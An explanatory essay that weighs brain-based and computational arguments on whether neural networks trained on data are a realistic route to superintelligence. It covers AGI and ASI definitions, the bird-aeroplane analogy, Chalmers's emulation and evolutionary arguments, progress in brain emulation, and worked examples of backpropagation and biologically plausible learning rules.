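# Whether AI systems that learn from data are a realistic route to superintelligence: the evidence from brains and from computation

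## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is hypothetical intelligence far above the human level. The leading AI systems of 2026, including the large language models behind chatbots and software agents, are neural networks, which are programs whose abilities come mostly from training on data rather than from rules written by programmers. People have long argued about whether such systems could reach human intelligence and then surpass it. Some compare them with brains, the one working example of general intelligence. Others study the limits of computation, asking what a network can compute, what it can learn in a reasonable time, and how much hardware it would need.

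### Neural networks and training

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total, for instance one that turns negative totals into zero. It then passes the result to other units. Units are usually arranged in layers, so that the input (the pixels of a picture, or text turned into numbers) enters at one end and an answer comes out at the other. What the network does depends on its weights, also called parameters, as well as on how its units are connected. Large networks have billions of parameters.

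Training sets the weights. They start out random, so the first answers are worthless. Take a network that predicts the next word of a text, and suppose that part-way through training it meets "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.20. The training program scores the error as −ln(0.20), about 1.61, where a perfect prediction would score zero. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error (the method for this is backpropagation), and moves each weight a small step in the helpful direction:

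new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the error with respect to that weight)

Here η is the size of the step. On the same sentence, the network might now give "Paris" a probability of 0.21, for an error of 1.56. That is a tiny improvement, but the program repeats the procedure over an enormous amount of text. The weights come to encode grammar, facts and much else because these all help predict the next word.

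This kind of prediction needs no human labels, since the text already contains the right answer. Networks can learn from images in the same way, by filling in missing or corrupted parts of a picture. In imitation, a network learns from examples of a person doing a task, such as a driver steering or an expert working through a problem, to produce what that person would have done. Reinforcement learning needs no examples of the right action. The system acts and receives a score for the outcome, such as a won game or software that passes its tests, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Developers of language models commonly use all of these methods in turn.

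"Learning from data" covers all machine learning methods, including learning from feedback on the system's own actions. It excludes systems whose knowledge people type in. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave the example of CYC, an encyclopedia-like store of facts and rules of thumb that workers had been adding to for over a decade. He doubted that such an approach would persuade anyone sceptical of superintelligence, and looked instead to machines that learn "in the same way a child does".

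### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that does about as well as humans across the range of cognitive tasks. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) shows that forecasters have made this definition more specific in different ways. Under one definition, the system must do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Under a similar one, common in surveys of experts, it must be able to do most human professions as well as a typical human. A third approach, from psychometrics, splits general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. A system could meet one definition but not another, for example if it did most paid office work but failed badly on long-term memory.

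Some researchers think human intelligence is the wrong standard for AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities, shaped by what our ancestors needed, and proposes measuring how fast a system learns important new skills. That may well be a better goal for research, but asking whether machines could surpass humans still requires some comparison with humans.

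Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, presses a harder complaint, that "human-level" has no definite meaning at all until somebody states the tasks and the resources. He writes the generality of an agent A as an average:

G(A; B) = the expected performance of A on tasks drawn from a distribution μ, within a budget B

The budget B limits computation, memory, examples and time. Whether a system counts as general may depend on the choice of μ and B. He argues that people differ too much to supply a standard μ, and that they fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. This objection is decisive for a mathematical proof, but a forecast can tolerate a vague threshold, much as one can say that a child will grow tall without fixing a height. The point about budgets is harder to dismiss, because a system that matches a chemist only after a million times as many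 examples, or at a million times her salary, has matched her in only some respects.

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which don't meet the full definition because they exceed humans only in particular domains. *AI as IA* (2025), an essay on using AI to augment human minds, gives as examples Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi.

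In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define superintelligence much more strictly. They use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first one to be superhuman at many of them, since current models already are. Artificial superintelligence, or "ASI", has to outperform large organisations of experts on virtually everything. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, limited to the technology of 2010 so that they can't build a superintelligence to solve it for them. An ASI must reliably beat them, and in perhaps a tenth of the time.

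A system could meet Bostrom's definition and still fall far short of this one. A machine might easily outclass the best living mathematician, lawyer, novelist and engineer in their own fields, but need so much hardware that only five copies could run at once. It would greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains, as Bostrom's definition requires. But if it competed with 30,000 experts to design a new airliner over ten years, the experts would put in 300,000 person-years. If each copy did the work of a hundred engineers, the five copies would put in the equivalent of 5,000. The machine would lose unless its designs needed about sixty times less work.

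The two definitions differ in what the machine has to beat. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom compared a superintelligence with "the best human brains". He did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Genewein and colleagues count a collective of millions of copies as a single ASI, so they needed to compare it with a collective of humans. They also grant that a system at expert level in all areas, but no higher, would arguably be an intermediate form of superintelligence. In the airliner case, the machine falls short of the higher bar largely because of the price of running more copies. Below, "superintelligence" has Bostrom's meaning unless the text refers to DeepMind's higher bar.

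### What "realistic" can mean

Calling neural networks a realistic route to superintelligence can mean that they resemble brains or that the computation is realistic. People switch between these two meanings, and each includes further distinctions.

The statement "neural networks are like brains" may simply be a description, which implies nothing about performance. It is true in some respects (many simple units, adjustable connections) and false or disputed in others. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which attains comparable results, and holds that a system can have either without the other.

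People may also use the same sentence as evidence that a design will work. Bostrom (2009) reasoned this way in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates the book of the same name. He placed approaches to AI on a spectrum from hand-written programs not based on biology to whole brain emulation, a detailed computer copy of a particular brain. He thought eventual success was "more certain" at the biological end, because researchers could reverse-engineer, piece by piece, the one physical system already known to have general intelligence. He added that an unnatural or hybrid approach might well succeed sooner.

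Computation adds three other requirements. The weakest is that the behaviour be computable in principle, meaning that some program would produce it given unlimited time and memory. A stronger requirement is that it be learnable in feasible time, meaning that a training procedure could find suitable weights with an amount of data and a number of steps that people could supply. The finished system must also be affordable to run and fast enough to be useful, on hardware that somebody could build.

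A task can be computable, and even take little computation, when no feasible amount of training would find the program for it. Decryption is an example. A program that contains the secret key can turn a coded message back into plain text in a fraction of a second. A learner that sees only coded messages and their plain versions has to discover the key or something equivalent, and ciphers are designed to make that infeasible.

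AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, fails differently. It maximises a score of intelligence that Hutter devised with Shane Legg:

score = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ, V(μ) is the reward that the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ, so simple environments count for more. This is one way to meet Majumdar's demand for a stated distribution of tasks, though it hardly resembles human life. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, described AIXI as code that would amount to a superintelligent agent if it had "sufficiently ridiculous" computing power, and called the amounts required physically impossible. But AIXI is incomputable, as Genewein and colleagues note, so no machine could run it exactly, however much computing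 power it had, and real programs can only approximate it from below. An exact specification of superintelligence therefore already exists, but nobody has built a superintelligent machine from it.

### The bird and the aeroplane

Writers on AI have used the history of flight to argue both for and against copying the brain. The comparison shows what resemblance can and cannot establish.

An airliner has no feathers and does not flap, yet it carries hundreds of people faster than any bird flies, so a machine need not resemble its natural counterpart to perform well. In the abstract for a talk (Auburn University, 2019), the AI researcher Ford credits the Wright brothers with asking different questions from most of their predecessors, about lift, stability and the dynamics of turning rather than flapping and feathers. He points out that the laws of aerodynamics hold for any wing, natural or artificial.

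Resemblance is not enough either. According to the University of Houston's series *The Engines of Our Ingenuity*, most early aeroplane designs had flapping wings, and they failed to get people off the ground because a wing that provides both lift and propulsion needs very complex motions. Early designers also left off the vertical tail because birds have none, but a bird can do without one only because it corrects its direction constantly and quickly, which those aeroplanes could not do. Copying a bird's wing caused trouble even for someone who wanted a flapping machine. In an account from UTIAS, the University of Toronto's aerospace institute, the builder of one recalls that his first wing, with hinges arranged like a bird's, did not work out very well. A layout with a moving centre panel, which no bird has, looked better in several ways.

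"Performance" also has to be defined for a particular task. In the National Wildlife Federation's *The Mystery of Flight*, the biologist Dial explains that birds turn much faster than aeroplanes, partly because a bird dips its whole inside wing while a plane moves only a flap. A machine can be much faster than a bird and carry far more, yet be less agile.

Resemblance could still be evidence in some ways. Birds proved that something heavier than air can fly, and they also offered hints about particular problems. Science News' *From the June 28, 1930, issue* (1930) attributed the Wrights' success at keeping their balance to their having watched how birds use flexible wing tips together with their tails. That is broadly consistent with Ford's version, in which the brothers took a method of control from birds but did not copy the flapping.

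The differences between birds and planes are poor evidence that a machine must be hard to build, and Daniel Kokotajlo makes the same argument about the brain in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. Evolution typically produces things that are complex, mysterious and efficient, even where a simple, wasteful design would serve human purposes almost as well or better. He therefore considers these traits of the brain "almost zero evidence" that transformative AI will be difficult. This argument works against anyone who reasons from the brain's intricacy alone, but not against someone who names a particular ability, shows that machines lack it, and gives a reason why no simple substitute would do.

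The forum post *brains planes blimps and algorithms* uses the analogy in the opposite way. It points out that a plane is much more like a bird than like a blimp, because planes and birds both have wings that give lift. This is also right, and the two uses of the analogy are compatible. The likeness between brains and AI systems matters if the feature they share is what produces intelligence. We know from aerodynamics that flight depends on the shape of the wing and doesn't require feathers, but the field has no agreed equivalent theory of intelligence. If intelligence comes from learning in large networks of simple units, today's systems already have the essential feature, but if it comes from something in the biology that they leave out, their likeness to brains is superficial.

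Guesses on this point easily go wrong. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that backpropagation was biologically unrealistic and that it "doesn't scale well" beyond networks of a few thousand neurons. He did not derive the second claim from the first, but he suggested that Hebbian learning, a more biologically realistic rule that strengthens connections between units active together, might scale better. Backpropagation has since trained networks with hundreds of billions of weights.

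The arguments about brains and computation bear on different senses of "realistic". If what the brain does is computation, its existence supports the claim that general intelligence is computable in principle and practical to run. It gives much weaker support to the claim that training a network would find the same abilities. Comparisons of learning rules and internal representations describe what brains and networks share, but they are evidence that a design will work only if there is further reason to think the shared feature matters. Likewise, a list of what brains have and machines lack is evidence that a design will fail only if there is further reason to think the missing features matter. Measurements of how much data brains and machines need bear on learnability. So do proofs that some learning problems are intractable (no algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially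 with the size of the problem) and worries about how a system trained on past data will cope with new situations. Theorems about what networks can express concern computability in principle, while estimates of the brain's computing power and the physical limits on hardware concern the resources needed to run the result. Arguments about a ceiling at the human level mostly concern learnability, though for anyone who adopts DeepMind's bar, the resources needed to run many copies also matter.

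## The brain as proof that general intelligence can be built

Human brains are physical objects with general intelligence, so a physical object can have general intelligence. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) bases two arguments for AI on this observation, and by "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. One argument is about copying a brain, and the other is about how brains came to exist. Getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes further premises.

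The emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.

Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

The evolutionary argument has two:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did that, we can produce AI before long.

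The conclusion is the same. "Before long" means within centuries. A "defeater" is something that stops people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build AI. Chalmers thought human-level AI was somewhat more likely than not to arrive before 2100, and said he would be surprised if it arrived within thirty years.

### Whether the brain is a machine

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. The heart and the kidneys are machines in this sense, and there is no biological evidence that the brain is an exception. Anyone who denies that the brain is a machine would have to hold that something non-physical intervenes in it and changes what people do, in a way that no artefact could reproduce. Chalmers is sympathetic to the idea that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence for this much stronger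 claim. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object to the last premise instead. They argue that a perfect emulation of a brain might behave like a person without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. That is reasonable here too, because Bostrom defines superintelligence by cognitive performance, and a machine that outperformed every human chemist would be just as important without an inner life.

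### What a computer can simulate

The premise about emulation needs the most support. People often defend it with the Church–Turing thesis, which the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed in the 1930s. According to the thesis, a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can compute anything that a person could compute by an "effective method". This is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without insight, as in long division. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "effective method" is an informal idea, but the formal definitions that logicians proposed all turned out to cover the same functions.

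The thesis is about following instructions. It does not imply that brains work by following instructions, or that a computer can simulate every physical process.

In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed the principle that a universal computing machine, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch noted that an ordinary Turing machine could not do this for the continuously varying systems of classical physics, because it works in discrete steps. He described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could. An ordinary computer can imitate a quantum computer to any desired accuracy, though perhaps extremely slowly.

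If Deutsch's principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, some program could simulate a brain. But the principle is a conjecture about the laws of physics, and it does not imply that anyone could find the program or run it with a practical amount of computation. *Toward a formal theory for computing machines* gives a more practical version, in which a Turing machine can simulate every physical system whose defining equations are known. For the brain, most of the work is in obtaining usable equations.

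A simulation need not be perfect to support Chalmers's argument. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the objection that the nervous system is continuous, so a tiny error in the size of one nerve impulse could greatly change what follows. He compared the nervous system with a differential analyser, a type of analogue computer. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print when computing π, but it could choose among values such as 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15 with suitable probabilities, and nobody could tell the two machines apart. Similarly, an emulated brain could give a reply that the original might have given, even if it was not the exact reply the original would have given.

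### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computer could match a human mathematician. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose some machine can prove exactly what a human mathematician can prove. Its results are then the theorems of a formal system F, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules.
2. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to write a sentence G, in the language of arithmetic, that amounts to "F does not prove G".
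3. If F is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation), F does not prove G.
4. In that case G is true, because it states just that.
5. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
6. So the mathematician can establish something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition. The same goes for any other machine.

The standard reply is that step 5 does not follow. The reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To prove G itself, the mathematician must also prove that F is consistent. But F was supposed to contain everything she can prove, so she would have to prove that her own mathematical reasoning is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If she is a machine, she can't do it either, so the argument already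 assumes she isn't a machine when it assumes she can.

Penrose replied that mathematicians can know that their methods are sound. But some mathematicians have felt sure of this and been wrong. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him to point out that it led to a contradiction.

Turing had already discussed the objection in 1950. He said that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect is free of such limits. Someone who finds a question that one machine gets wrong also hasn't beaten all machines, since another might answer it correctly.

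Chalmers has a different reply. Even if Lucas and Penrose are right that the brain does something no algorithm can do, engineers might build devices that do it too, by using the quantum processes to which Penrose attributes this ability. This would save the emulation argument, but it wouldn't answer the objection for today's neural networks, which run on ordinary digital computers. The reply about consistency answers it for them as well, and is the stronger of the two.

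### Copying a brain in practice

Whole brain emulation attempts what Chalmers's premise describes and is the route to AI that stays closest to the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation more strictly than Chalmers does. An emulation must produce the brain's behaviour through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation only has to match the outputs. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary might write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation of that person's brain would have the memory or report that it was missing.

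The work has three parts. Researchers record the activity of a living brain, then slice a preserved brain into very thin sections and trace its wiring under a microscope, and finally build a working model from both kinds of data. The full wiring diagram is the "connectome". Zanichelli and colleagues give the following picture of progress as of 2025:

| Animal | Wiring traced at the level of single synapses | Neurons recorded at once |
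|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | Complete, in about ten datasets | About 50% |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% |
| Fruit fly | Complete | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 120,000 neurons | About a million, or 1% |
| Human | About 1 mm³ of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain | Very small local samples |

Checking by hand is far from finished even in these samples. In the human sample, people had fully corrected the tracing of only 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons.

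The cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first roundworm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, tracing the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost around $9 trillion. Human neurons are also larger and harder to trace than those of a baby zebrafish.

A harder problem is that a wiring diagram does not determine what the brain does. Electron microscopy gives little information about which chemicals a synapse uses or how strongly it acts, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem. Even for the roundworm, which has just 302 neurons and whose wiring diagram was published in 1986, models so far reproduce only some basic behaviours.

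The fruit fly has attracted the most attention. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of its whole brain in which each neuron adds up incoming signals and fires when the total reaches a threshold. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and are needed for the fly to start feeding, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. The researchers had not trained the model to feed, so this is a success for the brain's wiring diagram.

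In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected this model, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a simulated body that walks, grooms itself and eats. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) explains that every 15 milliseconds, software turns events such as contact with food into currents in particular sensory neurons, and reads a few output neurons to set turning, forward speed and the extension of the mouthparts. The body has 87 joints, so something other than those few neurons must determine how the legs move. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had released the brain model but not the link to the body, which was the new part.

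Later in 2026, people posted more demonstrations, in videos of virtual flies playing computer games. These followed the release of a connectome for the male fly's whole central nervous system, which has about 166,700 neurons according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026). The neuroscientist Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of those he examined lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in the music game Beat Saber had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it saw.

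The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away". Chalmers's premise allows centuries, so it would still be true if emulation took several times as long. But the method cannot yet copy a fly, so it does not compete with today's AI systems and is relevant to them mainly as an argument about what is possible.

### Turing's Wager

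Watching what people do, without examining the brain itself, may not be enough to work out the brain's program. Turing described a small program he had written for the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to a new number, and suggested that even a thousand years would be too short. Trying a new number every two seconds for a thousand years would cover about 16 billion of the ten million billion possibilities, or less than two in every million.

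Later writers call this Turing's Wager and use it against attempts to model the brain, but Turing was answering people who said that humans can't be machines because nobody can write down rules for everything a person does. His program showed that a system can follow exact rules that no observer could discover, so failing to find the rules of human behaviour doesn't show that there are none.

In *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager* (2017), Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues think Turing's challenge still stands for neuroscience. The brain has tens of thousands of inputs and does far more complicated calculations than any one programmer's code does, and there are more candidate equations than atoms in the observable universe. They accept that measurements inside the brain narrow the search, as a voltmeter inside the Manchester computer would have. They conclude that a full mathematical description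 would take a very long time, not that it is impossible. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further and argue that nobody can obtain the necessary models.

The Wager is less of a threat to machines that learn. A learner does not need to recover the brain's own program, since any program that performs as well will do. The difficulty also depends on the kind of program. If Turing's machine had doubled each number, anyone could have worked it out after a few tries. His challenge makes sense only if the program scrambled its input, as a cipher does. Human language evidently isn't scrambled to that degree, because networks trained on text can write fluently about combinations of subjects they never saw in training. It is much less clear whether the same holds for everything else people can do.

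### Evolution and the luck of observers

Evolution produced human intelligence without a plan or any understanding of intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out that a selection effect makes this weaker evidence that intelligence is easy to find than it seems. Anyone who asks how hard intelligence is to find must live on a planet where it evolved, however rarely that happens.

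Suppose a million planets have life, and two hypotheses about how easily intelligence evolves seem equally likely at first. If it evolves easily, it appears on half of the planets, which gives 500,000 civilisations. If it is hard to evolve, it appears on one planet in 100,000, which gives ten.

Every civilisation finds intelligence in its own past, whether the easy or the hard hypothesis is true. That observation therefore has probability 1 on both, and the odds between them stay even. Treating Earth as a planet picked at random would wrongly put the probability of finding intelligence on it at 0.5 on the easy hypothesis and 0.00001 on the hard one, so the evidence would seem to favour the easy hypothesis by 50,000 to 1.

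This second calculation follows the Self-Sampling Assumption, on which observers should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers of some suitable kind. Some philosophers add the Self-Indication Assumption, on which one's own existence favours hypotheses with more observers. That multiplies the odds by 500,000 to 10 and restores the figure of 50,000 to 1. Philosophers still disagree about whether to add this second assumption, and it has strange consequences. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the hard hypothesis gives intelligence a chance of one in 10^1000 per planet. Someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that this hypothesis is false, even if all the other evidence favoured the hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one. It would be better if the evolutionary argument didn't depend on the Self-Indication Assumption.

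The abilities of crows and octopuses are evidence that some steps towards intelligence are easy to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Human observers would exist whether or not octopuses were intelligent, so the selection effect doesn't cancel this evidence. If such a lineage had a 50% chance of getting from a worm's nervous system to an octopus's abilities when that step is easy, and a 0.1% chance when it is hard, finding those abilities in octopuses would favour "easy" by 500 to 1.

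That result covers only the abilities that evolved more than once. The common ancestor already had a nervous system, so the origin of nervous systems could have taken extraordinary luck. Human-level intelligence has appeared only once, although humans may have kept other species from evolving it by occupying the niche first. An octopus brain may also work in a way that doesn't scale up, much as a chess program can't be extended into a general reasoner. In a set of slides, Shulman leaves open the possibility that going from the intelligence of a chimpanzee or a crow to that of a human was a hard step, or that the ancestral brain happened to be unusually easy to extend.

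The timing of evolution gives some further evidence. An evolutionary step is "hard" if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where life gets through several hard steps in time, the steps tend to be spaced fairly evenly, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of habitability. Earth probably had about a billion habitable years left when humans appeared, which suggests fewer than eight hard steps in its history. The even spacing also makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. The physicist Brandon Carter drew a gloomier conclusion from similar facts. He argued that because intelligence took most of Earth's habitable lifetime to appear, it probably takes far longer on a typical planet and usually never appears.

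Shulman and Bostrom find strong support for the evolutionary argument if one accepts the Self-Indication Assumption, and mixed evidence, perhaps moderate support, without it. The argument is best supported for the evolution of simple nervous systems into clever animals. This is arguably the part that matters for AI, because engineers can run their machines on electricity and don't need to reinvent the cell.

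The argument still needs a reason to think engineers can do what evolution did. They could rerun evolution on computers, but doing so directly would take an enormous amount of computation. They might instead be able to search more cleverly. Engineers can set tests that gradually get harder, and they can select for intelligence alone, whereas natural selection was also shaped by parasites, hunger and the energy needs of a large brain. These are good reasons to expect their search to need less computation, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the reduction would be five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

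### From some machine to a machine that learns

Neither argument is about training on data. An emulation would copy its connections from measurements of an existing brain, and evolution worked by selecting among genomes. Chalmers lists machine learning as one possible route to AI, alongside emulation, artificial evolution and programming by hand, but neither argument gives a reason to prefer it to the others. Someone could accept every premise and still think that no amount of training will produce a generally intelligent network.

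The brain is relevant to AI systems that learn from data because brains learn too. Nobody is born able to do chemistry, and evolution only had to produce a baby that could grow up to learn it. In 1950 Turing guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to imitate a person in conversation. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would have needed fifty years to write that much, with no mistakes. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable", he wrote, and he proposed that engineers follow evolution's approach by writing a program that simulates a child's mind, which teachers could then educate.

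Turing divided an adult mind into its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience. Engineers would write the initial state of a "child machine", see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution. The machine's structure corresponded to hereditary material, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change that might fix it.

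Turing had also tried teaching a simple machine with rewards and punishments, and saw that they could be only part of the method. If a pupil is taught only this way, the amount of information it receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so learning a poem by heart would take many punishments. He therefore wanted another channel, such as a language in which the teacher could give instructions. Developers of modern language models likewise combine rewards with another channel, the prediction of text. Turing also expected that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was happening inside the machine, which is true of large networks today.

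Turing's plan depends on two assumptions that the existence of brains doesn't support. He hoped that a child's brain has "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that people could program something like it. He also assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. If evolution built a great deal into the newborn brain, engineers must either discover it and build it into the machine, or give the machine enough extra training to learn it.

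## Whether brains learn as neural networks do

A brain learns mainly by changing the strength of its synapses, the contacts through which one neuron signals to another. A human brain has roughly a hundred trillion of them. When a tennis player hits the ball into the net, some of these synapses should become stronger and others weaker, but the bad shot doesn't show which ones. Working out which synapses to change, and in which direction, is called the credit assignment problem. Artificial neural networks solve it with backpropagation, but nobody yet knows how brains solve it.

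### Backpropagation by hand

The smallest network that shows the method has one input, one output and a hidden unit between them. The weight w₁ connects the input to the hidden unit, and w₂ connects the hidden unit to the output. The hidden unit turns negative totals into zero and passes positive ones on unchanged. Suppose the input x is 2, w₁ is 0.5, w₂ is 0.8 and the correct output is 2.

The forward pass computes the answer:

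- hidden unit: h = w₁ × x = 0.5 × 2 = 1
- output: y = w₂ × h = 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

The output is 1.2 too low. A common measure of error is half the squared difference, which gives E = ½ × (0.8 − 2)² = 0.72.

The backward pass finds the slope of E with respect to each weight. A change in w₁ alters h, which alters y, which alters E. By the chain rule of calculus, the overall slope is the product of the slopes along the way:

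- slope of E with respect to y: y − 2 = −1.2
- with respect to w₂: −1.2 × h = −1.2
- with respect to h: −1.2 × w₂ = −0.96
- with respect to w₁: −0.96 × x = −1.92

Both weights have negative slopes, so both increase. With a step size of 0.1, w₂ rises from 0.8 to 0.92 and w₁ from 0.5 to 0.692. The network now outputs 1.27, and the error falls from 0.72 to 0.26.

Trial and error would find the same slopes. If w₁ goes up to 0.501 and nothing else changes, the error drops to 0.71808, which implies a slope of about −1.92. But this takes a separate run for every weight, so a network with a billion weights would need a billion runs to make one small improvement. Backpropagation gets all the slopes from one backward pass, which takes only a few times as much computation as the forward pass.

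### Why a brain could hardly do this

Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, criticised backpropagation as a theory of the brain in a 1989 article in *Nature*, "The recent excitement about neural networks". He pointed out that it would require information to travel rapidly backwards along the axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals to other cells, and he thought this very unlikely.

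Separate feedback fibres could carry the errors instead, but their synapses would need to match the forward weights. In the example, the slope for h is −1.2 × w₂, so the right change to the first synapse depends on the strength of the second, which is on a different cell. The feedback fibre would need its own synapse with a strength of 0.8, and would have to adjust it to 0.92 after the first step. Researchers call this the weight transport problem. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) ranks it as one of the two most serious objections. The other is that errors in backpropagation travel without affecting the activity of the units, while feedback in the brain, as far as anyone knows, works by changing neurons' activity.

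The errors also have exact sizes and can be positive or negative. But a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, and according to Dale's principle its synapses either all excite other cells or all inhibit them. Bartunov and colleagues consider this a weaker objection. A brain could represent a negative number with a second group of neurons, or with firing below some baseline.

Timing is a further problem. Backpropagation alternates between a forward and a backward phase, and Bartunov and colleagues knew of no straightforward evidence that brains do this. The update for w₁ also uses x, and the update for w₂ uses h, so each synapse must retain a trace of past activity until the error arrives. For tasks that unfold over time, the standard method stores the network's activity at every moment and then works through the record in reverse. If a pupil's brain used this method and a teacher told the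 pupil after an hour that a proof was wrong, the brain would have to work back through its activity over that hour.

These are good reasons to doubt that the brain runs the textbook algorithm, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it gets similar information in another way. Researchers have since proposed many learning rules that would provide such information.

### Rules that a brain might use

In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) dropped the requirement that feedback weights match forward weights. Their method, called feedback alignment, sends the errors back through fixed random weights. They found that networks with several layers still learned, as effectively as with backpropagation on a variety of tasks.

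The small network shows how this can work. Suppose that the feedback weight is −0.3, which has the wrong sign, and that the hidden unit can now take negative values. The hidden unit receives −1.2 × −0.3 = 0.36 instead of −0.96, so w₁ goes down when it should go up. After six or seven steps h is negative, and the error eventually climbs to about 4.5. But w₂ still learns correctly from the hidden unit's output. Because h is negative and the network's output needs to be positive, w₂ falls until it is negative too. By the sixteenth step the network's output is 1.92, close to the correct 2. The forward weight now has the same sign as the random feedback weight, so the feedback pushes w₁ in the right direction.

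According to *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates*, this alignment works well in shallow networks but less well as layers are added. Other rules keep the feedback weights closer to the forward weights. In "sign symmetry", each feedback weight matches its forward partner only in sign. A rule described in the University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) uses random fluctuations in the firing of artificial neurons to detect where the two sets of connections differ, so distant synapses can match each other without communicating directly. The rule answers the weight transport objection in principle, but nobody has shown that real synapses follow it.

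Target propagation removes the separate channel for errors. Its feedback connections learn to run the forward computation in reverse, and give each layer a target for its activity. In the example, an output of 2 with w₂ = 0.8 would require h = 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5, so the hidden unit's target is 2.5, and w₁ changes to bring h closer to it. Each layer can compute its own error from its activity and its target.

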